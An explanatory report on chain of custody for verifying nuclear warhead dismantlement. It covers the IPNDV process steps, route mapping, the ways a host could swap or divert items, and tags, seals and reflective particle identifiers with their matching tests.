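# Chain of Custody for Nuclear Warheads: Tags, Seals and Monitoring Through Dismantlement

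## What has to be tracked when a warhead is dismantled

A nuclear warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. It contains conventional high explosive and either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which specialists call special nuclear material. Dismantling a warhead means separating the explosive from the nuclear material. Under an inspection agreement, the host is the state that owns the warheads and the plants, and the inspector is the party checking on it. Inspectors can't watch the dismantlement directly because they may not learn the warhead's design. They therefore depend on a chain of custody, the procedures and records that show where each accountable item has been and that nobody has altered or exchanged it. An accountable item is any warhead, component or container that the agreement requires the parties to track.

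"Chain of custody" has had no settled official meaning for warheads. In the slides for *Warhead Monitoring*, a talk from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Rhoades and DeLand (2011) defined it as keeping track of an accountable item, and making sure that it stays secure and genuine, over an agreed span of its life. But in the accompanying paper, they complained that policymakers had not agreed on what the term meant, so each designer of monitoring equipment had to guess.

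### From the bunker to the stored parts

When the U.S. Air Force no longer wants a warhead that is on a land-based missile, a crew removes it at the silo and drives it to the base's maintenance building. It then goes in a storage container to a bunker. It may spend years at a central military store, among reserve warheads and others that the military has declared excess. Department of Energy vehicles then carry it to Pantex, in Texas, which, according to Rhoades and DeLand, was the department's only site for storing, maintaining and dismantling warheads.

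The clearest account of what happens next is the *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which brings together more than 25 states with and without nuclear weapons. The report divides the whole process into 14 steps. The first five cover the journey just described, steps 6 to 10 take place inside the dismantlement plant, and the last four take the separated parts to other sites and to final disposal or reuse. The actual steps would depend on each country's weapons programme, as the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office notes in *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*.

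When the warhead arrives at the plant, it waits in a storage room, still in its closed container. IPNDV places warhead confirmation at this stage. This is the measurement that first establishes that the object is a warhead of the declared kind. Instruments detect radiation through the container wall, and a device called an information barrier hides the raw readings and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The inspectors also attach identifying marks and seals and compare the container with the host's paperwork. The host then moves the container to the dismantlement cell, the closed room where technicians will take the warhead apart. For security reasons the inspectors do not see this move, but they check their marks and seals again at the cell door.

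Before dismantlement starts, inspectors examine the cell and put monitors on its entrances. They wait outside until the parts come out in sealed containers, some holding special nuclear material and others explosive. Inspectors measure the containers, search the cell for anything left behind, and attach new marks and seals. The containers then make a second unobserved move to a storage room in the plant, where inspectors periodically repeat the measurements until the parts leave for good.

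Dismantlement changes what inspectors have to track. One container goes into the cell and several come out, and the tags and seals on the first give them no direct information about the others. IPNDV describes restoring the chain of custody after dismantlement, but acknowledges that without direct observation nobody can be completely certain that the host has diverted no material. Its experts settle for many indirect observations that together give acceptable assurance.

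### Why a good measurement goes stale

A measurement describes the object in front of the instrument at the time. Suppose inspectors confirm a warhead on the first day, and on the tenth day see a container of the same shape and colour at the cell door. If someone could have swapped the contents in between, the warhead may now be somewhere else, and the first day's measurement can't rule that out.

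Let *c* be the probability that the object measured on the first day was a warhead, and *s* the probability that the host has since swapped it for a dummy without leaving signs. The probability that the container at the cell door holds a warhead is then *c* × (1 − *s*). With invented values of 0.99 for *c* and 0.3 for *s*, this is about 0.69. A perfect detector would raise it only to 0.70, because nearly all of the doubt comes from the nine days after the measurement.

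Unlike the failure rate of a light bulb, *s* depends on deliberate choices, because a host that intends to cheat chooses which container to target and when. If nothing has protected the container, the inspector has no grounds for assigning *s* any particular value below 1, and the first measurement proves nothing about what is in the container now.

Each radiation measurement near a warhead, including a repeat measurement at the door, needs an information barrier and prior negotiation. IPNDV's experts expected more confidence in detecting plutonium than uranium, and found explosive harder to confirm than either. A repeat measurement may also show only that the container holds enough plutonium to pass the test, without establishing that it holds the same warhead that passed before.

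The chain of custody exists to preserve continuity of knowledge, which means that inspectors can still rely on an earlier finding about an item without measuring it again.

### Tags, seals and enclosures

A tag, or unique identifier, is a feature that identifies one particular object. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that helped to found IPNDV, explains in *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* that the feature may be intrinsic to the object or applied to it, and that the simplest kind is a serial number or bar code. A tag must be attached so that it cannot be moved to another object without leaving signs. Moving a tag undetectably is called lifting, and it gives the substitute the original's identity.

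A seal records that somebody has opened a closure. Unlike a lock, it need not keep anybody out. A lock is of little use to an inspector when the host holds the keys to its own bunkers. A seal can be flimsy, provided that nobody can open and reclose it, or replace it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. Doing either undetected is called a defeat.

An alarm reports an entry while it is happening, whereas an ordinary seal holds its evidence until an inspector comes to read it, perhaps months later. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), a Los Alamos team whose job was to attack seals, regard this delay as a basic weakness because it gives an intruder time to erase the evidence or make a counterfeit seal. But an alarm's signal has to get out of the building, and the same team points out that an intruder can easily block it.

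Seals also detect entry only where the designer expected it, so an adversary can drill through the side of a container without touching the seal on its lid. A tamper-indicating enclosure shows signs of entry anywhere on its surface. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) applies the idea at three sizes: the casing of a seal or camera, the container around a monitored item, and an entire room with treated walls, floor and ceiling.

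Tags and seals compensate for each other's limits. A tag alone confirms that the inspector has the right container, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the contents. If a seal has no unique identifier, the inspector may find it intact on the wrong container.

A check can fail by passing an item that someone has tampered with (a false accept) or by flagging one that nobody has touched (a false reject). If inspectors check 100 containers five times each, and one check in a hundred gives a false reject, they should expect about five flags even when the host is entirely honest. Two suspicious governments must then explain each flag to each other. Looser criteria would reduce the number of false rejects but increase false accepts. This is a practical problem because surfaces meant to reveal tampering also pick up scratches and breaks in ordinary industrial use, as Smartt and Gastelum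 note.

### When the suspect owns the building

Much of this equipment resembles what companies and governments use in ordinary security, such as seals that protect cargo, records and nuclear material from thieves. The resemblance can mislead, because the adversary is different. In domestic security, as Johnston and colleagues describe it, the defenders own the assets and the buildings, and the attackers are usually few and have limited means. In treaty monitoring, the suspected cheat is the state that signed the treaty. It owns the warheads and the plant and has national laboratories to work on defeating a seal, while the inspectors spend much of the time outside.

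Ownership affects even who handles the seals. Inspectors may not be allowed to touch a warhead container, so the host's staff may fit and remove the seals while the inspectors watch. A technician who wants to cheat can leave a seal slightly open or secretly swap it for another. According to the Los Alamos team's 2005 paper, few seals, if any, allowed for a dishonest installer. Johnston (2001) had already observed in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament at all. Both papers are old, and in the 2005 one the team promotes its own alternative design. Its judgment of other products therefore calls for some caution, but the argument about ownership doesn't depend on it.

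The container, too, may belong to the host, in which case the inspector may be unable to coat or modify it. Cameras and detectors stay in the host's building between visits, whoever supplied them, so each side has to check them. Equipment authentication is the inspector's check that a device works as described and that nobody has altered it. Equipment certification is the host's check that the device is safe and does not leak secrets.

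A host also has its own custody system, kept for its own purposes. *Tagging and fissile material verification concepts for nuclear warhead dismantlement* (Argonne National Laboratory, 1990) describes treaty tags and seals as an overlay on that system. The host's records are useful to an inspector, but they come from the party under suspicion. A good inventory system can also be mistaken for a security system. Inventory means counting and locating things, and Johnston and colleagues warn that devices meant for it, such as radio tags, are often later treated as protection against an adversary their designers never considered.

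IPNDV's dismantlement scenario, by contrast, assumed that the host would comply fully and cooperatively with the agreement. This was a sensible way to find out whether the procedures could fit into a working plant at all, but it leaves largely untested how well they would work against a host trying to defeat them.

### What the host has to protect

Even an honest host has reasons to refuse some requests. The most obvious is secrecy, which covers much more than blueprints. IPNDV notes that even the mass and centre of gravity of a container holding a warhead are probably classified, so weighing the container may not be allowed. Under the American rules that Rhoades and DeLand described in 2011, the number of warheads at a given location and their movements were secret, yet a custody record consists largely of such facts.

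Because a warhead contains explosive, any device on or near it must first pass strict safety and security reviews. A seal that works well in the laboratory can still fail them. For a monitor on the outside of a container, Rhoades and DeLand list questions for the designer: whether fitting it requires changes to the container, whether it interferes with handling, whether it changes how crews tie the container down in a vehicle, and whether the mounting is safe in transport.

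The last difficulty is that warheads are also moved and taken apart for legitimate reasons other than dismantlement, which can look much like cheating to outsiders. The American site that dismantles warheads also repairs and refurbishes them, and a life-extension programme may bring in every warhead of a type, in many cases to take it apart and fit new parts. Other warheads leave the stockpile for disassembly and analysis or for flight tests, and some never return. Even a routine stocktaking could break the chain of custody, depending on how close staff need to get to the containers. After such work, a warhead might stay outside the monitoring system until the next inspection, which could be many months away.

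How much of the maintenance traffic matters depends on where the chain of custody begins. The Sandia paper was written with a treaty in mind that would track all warheads throughout their lives, including those still in service. A chain that begins when a retired warhead reaches the dismantlement plant avoids most of this traffic, although maintenance still takes place in the same building. However, it can't show where the warhead was before it arrived.

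### Where treaties stand

No treaty now requires any of this. Verification under past agreements focused on delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry warheads, and no US-Russian treaty had inspectors verify that warheads were dismantled. The last of these treaties, New START, was signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Its on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

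The Kremlin said the day after the expiry that both sides saw a need for early talks, and American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a multilateral treaty, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026). These contacts produced little, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, described Moscow and Washington as having no arms control treaties, no tacit understandings and no negotiations on new ones for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they do not limit arsenals.

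On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they announced no concrete arms control agreement. China has about 600 warheads, and the other two have more than 5,000 each. China still wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

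Experience with warhead custody therefore comes mostly from laboratory work and rehearsals. The United States and Britain have worked on it together, Britain and Norway have run exercises, and IPNDV held a one-day walk-through of its dismantlement scenario in 2017.

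## Mapping the route and the points where an item could be swapped

A seal on a storage container is useless in the dismantlement cell, where technicians take the warhead out. Planners therefore have to know what happens to the warhead at each stage before they choose any device. They start by mapping the route and marking every place where someone could remove, replace or alter an accountable item.

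A working group of American and British specialists under the two countries' 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement has turned this into a set procedure, which Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody*. The group concentrated on the part of IPNDV's sequence that takes place inside the dismantlement plant.

### Drawing the process and its boundaries

The planners first write down what the chain of custody must achieve. The host usually wants to protect secrets, maintain safety and limit interference with the plant's other work. The inspector wants to detect unauthorised access to an item, undeclared moves or alterations, and tampering with inspection equipment. The planners then list the operations these requirements apply to, by questioning experts or watching the work. Krementz and colleagues warn that errors made here grow in later stages. For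 example, if the planners overlook a stop in a corridor, they won't assign a seal or a camera to it.

Next they sort the operations by what happens to the item. A static process, such as storage, leaves it unchanged and in the same place. A transit process moves it in its closed container. In a dynamic process the item stays in one place, but staff open or change its container or remove parts from the item.

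The planners can now draw boundaries around the item. A boundary may be the walls of a room, or a container or vehicle that travels with the item. Where tools and parts have to pass in and out frequently, it may be only a line covered by cameras, radiation detectors or a laser curtain. Such a line deters people because a crossing would leave a record, but it can't physically stop them.

Finally, the planners look for the openings and weak points in each boundary, note what passes through them, and assign a measure to each. The measure might be a seal or a camera, an inspector who keeps the container in sight, or a check that the building matches its drawings. Symbols on the finished chart show where inspectors apply, check and remove each measure, and which rooms they may not enter. For the route inside the plant, a simplified chart might look like this:

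| Operation | Type | Boundaries in place | What crosses them | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead waits in storage | Static | Container, room | Staff, other containers | Seals on container and door, camera |
| Warhead moves to the cell | Transit | Container, vehicle | Nothing should enter or leave the container | Seal on container, checks at both ends |
| Technicians dismantle it | Dynamic | Cell walls, monitored doorway | Warhead, tools, separated parts | Searches, cameras and detectors at the doorway |
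| Parts move to storage | Transit | New containers, vehicle | Nothing should enter or leave the containers | New tags and seals |
| Parts wait in storage | Static | New containers, room | Staff, other containers | Seals on containers and door, camera |

The boundaries column shows where protection is weakest. In storage, a thief has to get through both the room and the container. The item loses the protection of the room during the move and of the container in the cell. Krementz and colleagues found intermediate diagrams of this kind useful for comparing options. They also learned to finish mapping the process before discussing measures, because mixing the two caused confusion.

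The group tried the method on an imaginary "plant within a plant", a disassembly area cordoned off from the rest of a weapons factory. Inspectors could enter the area but not the rooms where technicians took weapons apart. The exercise tested whether planners could use the charts, not whether the resulting chain of custody would detect cheating. The group also excluded normal production work, so the study didn't cover the maintenance traffic that can look like cheating.

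The choice of building affects the amount of that traffic. In *Verified Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Axelsson, Schofield and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds: a warhead plant in active use, a warhead plant not used for the active stockpile, a converted industrial building, and a new plant designed for dismantlement. They preferred the existing plant without active stockpile work. The new plant came last, mainly because they considered it important that it be ready as soon as an existing one. When they relaxed that condition, it came first. How well inspectors could verify dismantlement in each building affected the ranking less.

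### Four ways to cheat

Mapping a warhead's route shows where the host could swap an item. Many of these points appear in the US Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997), a study of how Russian inspectors might monitor dismantlement at Pantex.

The host could cheat at the start by presenting a dummy and keeping the real warhead elsewhere. The seals would stay intact and the tags would match, because the host would not need to swap anything later. To expose the deception, inspectors would need reliable confirmation that the object is a warhead, a record of its earlier history, or preferably both.

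Even if the object is genuine at the start, the host could exchange it later. A 1991 report to Congress, outlined in the study's *Detailed Summary of Previous Dismantlement Studies*, treated custody as a separate task from identification because inspectors needed assurance that nobody had replaced the warhead with a surrogate during transport or temporary storage. Evidence of a swap would be a broken seal, a tag that doesn't match, a camera recording of an unscheduled opening, or a radiation measurement that differs from the earlier one.

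Inside the plant, the host could remove the warhead or some of its parts through an undeclared exit or in ordinary traffic. Some parts are small enough to hide under a coat. The container's seal can't reveal the removal because technicians have already opened the container legitimately. Inspectors would look for hidden exits before dismantlement begins, measure every container that comes out, and search the cell afterwards for anything left behind.

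The last method is to present surplus parts as the product of dismantlement. A plant that has worked on warheads for decades may have old parts in store. Suppose ten warheads enter the dismantlement area, but the host takes apart only nine and adds an old pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, to the nine that come out. Inspectors who only count would find ten warheads in and ten pits out, while one warhead was still intact.

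Inspectors could expose this in two ways. They could search the dismantlement area beforehand for old parts, or they could compare the radiation signature of each warhead with the signatures of the parts said to have come from it. The comparison was appealing in the 1990s because it didn't require inspectors to enter the area. American specialists had demonstrated one version on a B83 warhead at Pantex in 1988. But the Department of Energy's study group wanted more trials on real warheads, and extensive tests in which people tried to fool the instruments.

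Another weakness of the surplus-parts trick is that the host still has to hide the tenth warhead or get it out of the area. A search of the cell or a monitored exit may therefore reveal a fraud that the signature comparison misses, so planners have good reason to cover each cheating route with more than one kind of evidence.

### How the first warhead enters the chain

The study group concluded that monitoring could confirm dismantlement at Pantex, assuming that the object arriving there was a nuclear warhead. Most of the difficulty is in verifying that assumption. An X-ray of the container could show whether the nuclear material inside was arranged as in a warhead, but it would also reveal the warhead's design. The group considered X-rays too sensitive even if the two countries had an agreement to exchange secret weapons data.

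Alternatively, inspectors can record the radiation signature of a known warhead and use it as a template for others of the same type. They must then be sure that the known warhead is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy when they record the template, every later dummy of the same construction will match it. The group found that a declaration by Pantex and a template made there could not together establish that a warhead was of the declared type. Inspectors would need evidence from before the warhead reached Pantex, while it was still in military custody. They would need the same evidence to tell strategic warheads from tactical ones, because they differ largely in which delivery system carries them and for what purpose.

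A warhead on a deployed missile offers the strongest evidence of this kind, and the group suggested validating the template there. A state that put dummies on its missiles to deceive inspectors would disarm those missiles for as long as the dummies stayed in place. But a chain that starts at the silo has the longest route to protect, and inspectors need access to an operational base. Inspectors may also never see a bomb or cruise missile on an aircraft, because crews don't normally keep these weapons loaded. The group asked for a separate study of where their custody should begin.

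If monitoring started at a depot, inspectors would first see the warhead in storage, after its removal from the missile. This would shorten the route and might avoid exposing some operational secrets, but the evidence would be weaker because the host could have put a dummy in the container before the inspectors arrived. Starting at the dismantlement plant would be simpler still, though inspectors would then depend almost entirely on warhead confirmation.

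A planner can therefore use measurements in place of some evidence about an object's history. In a study of warhead verification, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) treated the two kinds of evidence as separate requirements. It defined provenance as a suitable chain of custody for warheads entering dismantlement, and authentication as validation of the warheads presented. It also required accountancy, meaning assurance that the host was not adding warheads to its stockpile beyond the agreed level.

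Accountancy matters because even a perfect chain of custody covers only the warheads that enter it. According to the 1991 report to Congress, it is extremely difficult to establish how many warheads a country had at the start, because warheads are easy to hide. The report also predicted that this uncertainty would matter more as stockpiles shrank. For example, 200 hidden warheads would be 2 per cent of a stockpile of 10,000 but 20 per cent of a stockpile of 1,000.

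American and Soviet scientists working with the Federation of American Scientists were more optimistic that year. According to the *Detailed Summary of Previous Dismantlement Studies*, they thought the uncertainty need not prevent a first round of cuts, although both countries would want better figures before cutting much more than half. Yet they too thought the hardest problem came at the start of the chain, in agreeing on how to verify that warheads submitted for dismantlement were authentic and intact.

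The Department of Energy's group drew a similar lesson from *Verification of Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads and Controls on Nuclear Materials* (1993). In it, Drell, Callan and colleagues from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged that the most important step came when a weapon was first declared and entered into the system.

### Limited and full custody

In the mid-1990s American officials favoured a "limited chain of custody". *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement* (1996) defines this as following a warhead from when the host declares it excess until the host has dismantled it and stored the nuclear material. A full chain would also cover warheads still in service. *End to End Warhead Monitoring*, a Sandia National Laboratories poster on a later research programme, shows a full chain running from a warhead's first registration through storage, maintenance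 and transport to dismantlement. The programme aimed to have the technology ready for field demonstrations by 2016.

A full chain would help with accountancy, because an unregistered warhead found at a monitored site would be evidence of cheating. But it would have to remain unbroken through everything the armed forces do with their weapons. Rhoades and DeLand give the example of a crew replacing a faulty warhead on a missile. The replacement leaves monitored storage and goes to the silo, while the faulty one comes back. As with warheads returning from maintenance, the faulty one may then go unmonitored until the next inspection, although the host's database lists it. They expected this to happen a few times a year, so a small number of warheads would always be temporarily unmonitored.

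How much that matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Drell and colleagues distinguished between detecting a Russian violation large enough to affect the strategic balance and detecting the leakage of a few warheads to another country. A small gap might be tolerable for the first purpose but not the second. They expected verification to be imperfect in any case, and left governments to weigh the risk of undetected cheating against the agreement's benefits.

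Even a limited chain can stop at different places inside the plant. In *Warhead Dismantlement Monitoring Options*, a chapter of the 1997 study, the group set out four arrangements at Pantex. All of them included declarations, checks in the storage area and custody as far as the gate of the dismantlement area. The group rated each arrangement twice, once for inspectors who received no secret design data and once for inspectors who did. The ratings for negotiability and for the effect on the plant in this table assume that they did not:

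| Arrangement | Confidence without design data | Confidence with design data | Ease of negotiating with Russia | Effect on plant | Cost up to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody to the gate only | Low | Moderate | High | Low | $2.5 million |
| Permanent inspection of everything entering or leaving a separate dismantlement area | Moderate | High | Low | Moderate | $12 million |
| Custody to and from the cell, with searches | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate | $6.5 million |
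| Custody to and from the cell, with observation of the dismantlement | Moderate | High | Low | High | $6.5 million |

Monitoring only as far as the gate would be cheap and easy to negotiate, but the surplus-parts trick could still fool inspectors. They could determine the number of warheads dismantled only if signature comparisons worked. Permanent inspection of a separate area would address this problem. Inspectors would search the area once, then control everything that went in or out. This would require a standing team, at an estimated $5.5 million a year, and even pedestrians would be inspected.

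Maintaining custody of a warhead as far as the dismantlement cell could be equally laborious. The warhead may visit several rooms during dismantlement, so its route doubles back and inspectors have to repeat their searches and measurements at each room.

The ratings in the first confidence column are surprisingly similar. For inspectors without design data, the group rated observation of the dismantlement no higher than custody to the cell door, although observers might see much of the work. Custody to the cell therefore looks like the best compromise in the table for these inspectors, as it offers the same confidence as permanent inspection or observation and is easier to negotiate than either. Its drawback is that the group thought it somewhat more likely to leak classified information than permanent inspection of a separate area. This conclusion depends on the ratings, which were the group's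 judgments. The costs were planning estimates for Pantex alone, and the group asked for a more quantitative analysis.

### Designing for three sets of equipment

A planner can ask whether suitable equipment exists only after settling the route, the boundaries and the starting point. *Mapping and Evaluation of Technologies for Maintaining Chain of Custody* (Weeks, Poland and Krementz, 2016) describes an attempt to answer this question in fiscal year 2015. Savannah River National Laboratory led a team from other American laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration and Pantex, with contributions from AWE.

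The team first drew up general frameworks for dismantling an imaginary warhead and for maintaining custody of it. It then designed three monitoring regimes, each with a different limit on equipment. In one, the team could use only what was approved for New START and the earlier START treaty. In another it could use anything ready for the field at the time, and in the third anything it expected to be ready within five years.

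Within each limit, the team looked for the best regime, balancing the needs of verification against equipment certification, cost and disruption to the plant. It assessed the results against criteria it had developed with advice from experts in the organisations that would have a stake in such a regime. The team used the weaknesses and gaps in one regime to help design the next, and the National Nuclear Security Administration used them in deciding what technology to develop.

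Keeping the warhead's route the same while changing the equipment helps the planner tell whether a gap comes from the equipment. If a gap appears with treaty-approved equipment but closes with equipment already fit for the field, both governments still have to accept the newer devices. If it closes only in the five-year case, the equipment needs further development. A gap that remains in all three regimes probably comes from the route or the limits on inspectors' access, and the planner has to revisit the route map.

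## Telling one item from another: tags and unique identifiers

A storage room may hold many containers of the same make and colour, and inspectors have to pick out the one they examined on their last visit. They can rely on its tag only if nobody can copy it convincingly or move it to another container.

It also matters which part carries the tag. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, give the example of a tank with a permanent tag on its fender. The owner could unbolt the fender and move it from tank to tank, so that each one passed inspection. A tag on the turret would work better if the turret was hard to remove and made up a large part of the tank's value. A tag on a warhead container has the same weakness as a tag on a fender, so the container needs a seal to tie its contents to the tag.

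### Serial numbers in arms treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Serial numbers could help the two sides track missiles awaiting destruction, but after the deadline any missile of that class was a violation, whatever its number.

START, signed in 1991, set numerical limits, so inspectors needed to know which missile they were looking at. The treaty required the owner to mark each missile built for a mobile launcher with a unique identifier, which was simply its production number. New START extended the requirement to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Inspectors could read the numbers on site and compare them with the data the two sides had exchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes inspections since the 1980s as generally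 serving to confirm what the parties have already told each other.

These numbers identified missiles and bombers, and no treaty put them on warheads. They also offered little protection against a determined forger. The United States had looked for stronger identifiers while negotiating START. Fuller, who managed part of this work at the Department of Energy, describes it in *US START TID Development Program* (2006) as a quest for identifiers of "extreme security". The work ran from 1986 to 1992 and produced the best-documented tag in the field, but START used production numbers instead.

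### Why an inventory label is not a security tag

A barcode is a serial number that a machine can read, and a radio tag sends its number to a reader without anyone needing to see the tag. Both are useful to an owner who wants to know where things are. The Department of Energy's *Tags and seals for controlling nuclear materials* (1993) explains that accounting for nuclear material in separate containers may mainly involve tracking the containers by their tags and seals. Tracking containers is much simpler than measuring material as it flows through a plant.

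But neither label proves that a container is the original. Anyone who can read a barcode can print a copy, and Chernikova and Axell (2013), in *A unique radioisotopic label as a new concept for safeguarding and tagging*, point out that even etched codes can be falsified. A simple radio tag always sends the same number, which someone can record and program into a second tag. Chernikova and Axell, who were proposing a rival kind of label, also put the battery life of powered radio tags at less than five years and note that metal interferes with the signal of any radio tag.

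Cryptography can prevent copying. Fetter and Garwin describe an electronic tag with a list of secret numbers in its memory. At each reading, the tag sends its serial number, the count of earlier readings and the next secret number, which it then erases. The inspector compares the secret number with a master list. Even if the host records every exchange, it learns only secret numbers that the tag will never use again.

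The host could still deceive an inspector who reads a tag like this from a distance, by relaying the reader's signal to the genuine tag in another building and sending back the correct reply. Fetter and Garwin propose including coded information about place and time in the reply. Cryptography also doesn't stop anyone from peeling the tag off and sticking it on another container, so the attachment itself has to show damage, for example by changing colour or melting when someone applies the solvent that dissolves the glue.

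### Patterns that nobody designed

The strongest tags use a physical structure that formed by chance. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) gives the reasoning of Don Bauder, who started this work at Sandia. Anyone with the same technology can reproduce a designed pattern, as counterfeiters had recently shown with credit card holograms. A forger can also copy any surface feature at the magnifications practical in the field, and any flat pattern, however complicated. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy, because the forger has no design to follow and must place each element individually.

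Bauder's idea led to the reflective particle tag. An inspector paints the object with a patch of clear resin containing flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron ore. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) describes a version with particles averaging about 0.18 millimetres across. The traditional recipe was 72 per cent particles by weight. An ultraviolet lamp hardens the patch within a few minutes, fixing thousands of flakes at random angles. Different flakes shine when the patch is lit from the left than when it is lit from the right. Tolk compares the resulting picture to a starry sky.

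The resin also protects against lifting. It has to grip the surface so well that it breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off, which makes the adhesive one of the hardest ingredients to choose. In pull tests by Merkle and colleagues, the traditional mixture stuck less firmly than mixtures with fewer flakes, so its resistance to lifting probably depends more on breaking up than on bond strength.

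Tolk assumed an adversary who might spend several million dollars forging a single tag and have years of unsupervised access to the original. He reported that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a well-designed tag, though he worked at the laboratory that had developed this type of tag.

### Enrolment, re-reading and the threshold

At enrolment, when the inspector first applies the tag, she photographs it under lights from different directions and stores the pictures as references. On the next visit she uses alignment marks on the tag to put the camera back in the same position and takes a new set. Tolk put the tolerance at about one millimetre, because a larger error changes which flakes shine.

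Early inspectors could compare instant prints by eye. Experienced operators matched them very reliably but couldn't always tell whether a group of bright spots had moved slightly, as it might in a careful forgery. Software instead calculates a score for how well the images match.

Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, describe one such program. It picks out patches in each picture that remain recognisable when the lighting or camera position changes a little, more than 12,000 of them in one example. It describes each patch by 128 numbers and looks for its closest counterpart in the other picture. It then chooses three matched pairs at random and calculates the shift, rotation and stretching that would lay one picture over the other. If the pictures show the same tag, most of the other matched patches should now land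 within one pixel of where they belong. The program repeats this many times and keeps the best fit. The score is:

*score = patches that agree with the best fit ÷ all patches in the new picture*

The team had 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, taken with the light in four positions. It compared one picture of each tag with the rest, which gave about 1.2 million comparisons. In 1,005 of them, both pictures showed the same tag under the same light. These genuine pairs scored 45 per cent on average, with a low of 3.28 per cent. The other pairs averaged 0.02 per cent, with a high of 0.46 per cent.

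Inspectors have to choose a threshold above which they accept a tag. At 2 per cent, the program would have judged every pair in this test correctly. At 0.3 per cent, all the genuine pairs would still pass, but so would at least one wrong pair (a false accept). At 10 per cent, no wrong pair would come close to passing, but some genuine tags would fail (false rejects).

A false reject is easier to correct than a false accept. The genuine pairs with low scores all had badly focused pictures, so an inspector who gets a low score can refocus and try again, whereas a false accept gives her no reason to check. She can therefore set the threshold well above 2 per cent.

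Because the camera returns to almost the same position, the team added a second test that rejected any pair needing a shift of 100 pixels or more, a rotation of 2 degrees or more, or a change of scale of 2 per cent or more. All 1,005 genuine pairs passed and no wrong pair did.

These results show how rarely two tags look alike by accident. They don't measure the chance of accepting a forgery, because none of the mismatched tags had been made to resemble another. A good forgery might score far above 0.46 per cent. The program also couldn't detect when someone had altered a small area of a genuine tag. The team planned to find such changes by subtracting one picture from the other. Lighting the tag from different directions does make forgery harder, because pictures of one tag lit from two directions were statistically no more alike than pictures of two different tags. A copy therefore has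 to reproduce several unrelated patterns at once.

Merkle and colleagues then tested how well people could use the system. In 1,543 trials with three tags, an operator removed and realigned the camera each time. The whole system worked in 86 per cent of the trials, and in every one of those it recognised the tag. The failures came from the software, and nearly three quarters of them occurred while it was reading the printed label used to find the right reference pictures. The team used only genuine tags, so the trials measured convenience and false rejects but not false accepts. The researchers were still working on how to tell a harmless scratch from a cut.

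### Signatures in the container itself

An inspector may not need to apply a tag if the container already has a random structure that can identify it. An ultrasonic scanner sends sound into the metal and records the echoes, which depend on the metal's grain and on small flaws in the welds. *Supporting Technology for Chain of Custody of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (Bunch, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory obtained ultrasonic images of microstructure that could serve as unique identifiers. In 2013, Chernikova and Axell considered ultrasonic reading of welds too new for anyone to judge its security or how long it would last.

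Eddy-current scans are another way to examine a metal wall. A coil carrying an alternating current induces small currents in the metal, and cracks, welds and changes in thickness disturb them. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2017), DeLand, Glaser and colleagues from Sandia and Princeton University proposed such scans mainly for finding holes that someone had made in an enclosure. They added that the pattern at the welds might also identify the individual enclosure, but they did not test the idea.

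Acoustic methods make the whole container vibrate and record its resonant frequencies. Fetter and Garwin suggested a sensor that would monitor standing sound waves inside a missile canister and show if anyone had opened it. Such readings depend on the contents as well as the walls, so they are useful for detecting a change. They are less obviously useful for telling containers apart, because two with the same design and contents should resonate in much the same way.

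The low-frequency electromagnetic signatures that Bunch and colleagues describe have a similar limit. Inspectors can use them for a quick yes-or-no check of whether a sealed metal container holds a particular component, without revealing classified information. But if every container with that component gives the same signature, inspectors can't use it to identify which container they have.

A tag that uses a structure in the container's own wall cannot be peeled off, but inspectors need access to the same spot with the same type of instrument on every visit.

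### Turning random structure into a key

Microchips from the same production line also have small, unintended differences in their electrical behaviour. Engineers call a circuit that measures these differences a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

Sandia Lab News' *SecuritySeal* describes a device that combines two physical unclonable functions (PUFs), one in a chip and the other in a network of resistors printed on a thin plastic film that sticks to the container. The device measures both PUFs and derives a private key and a matching public key from the result. At enrolment, the inspector records the public key and the device's serial number. The private key never leaves the device, which derives it from the PUFs each time it is needed instead of storing it.

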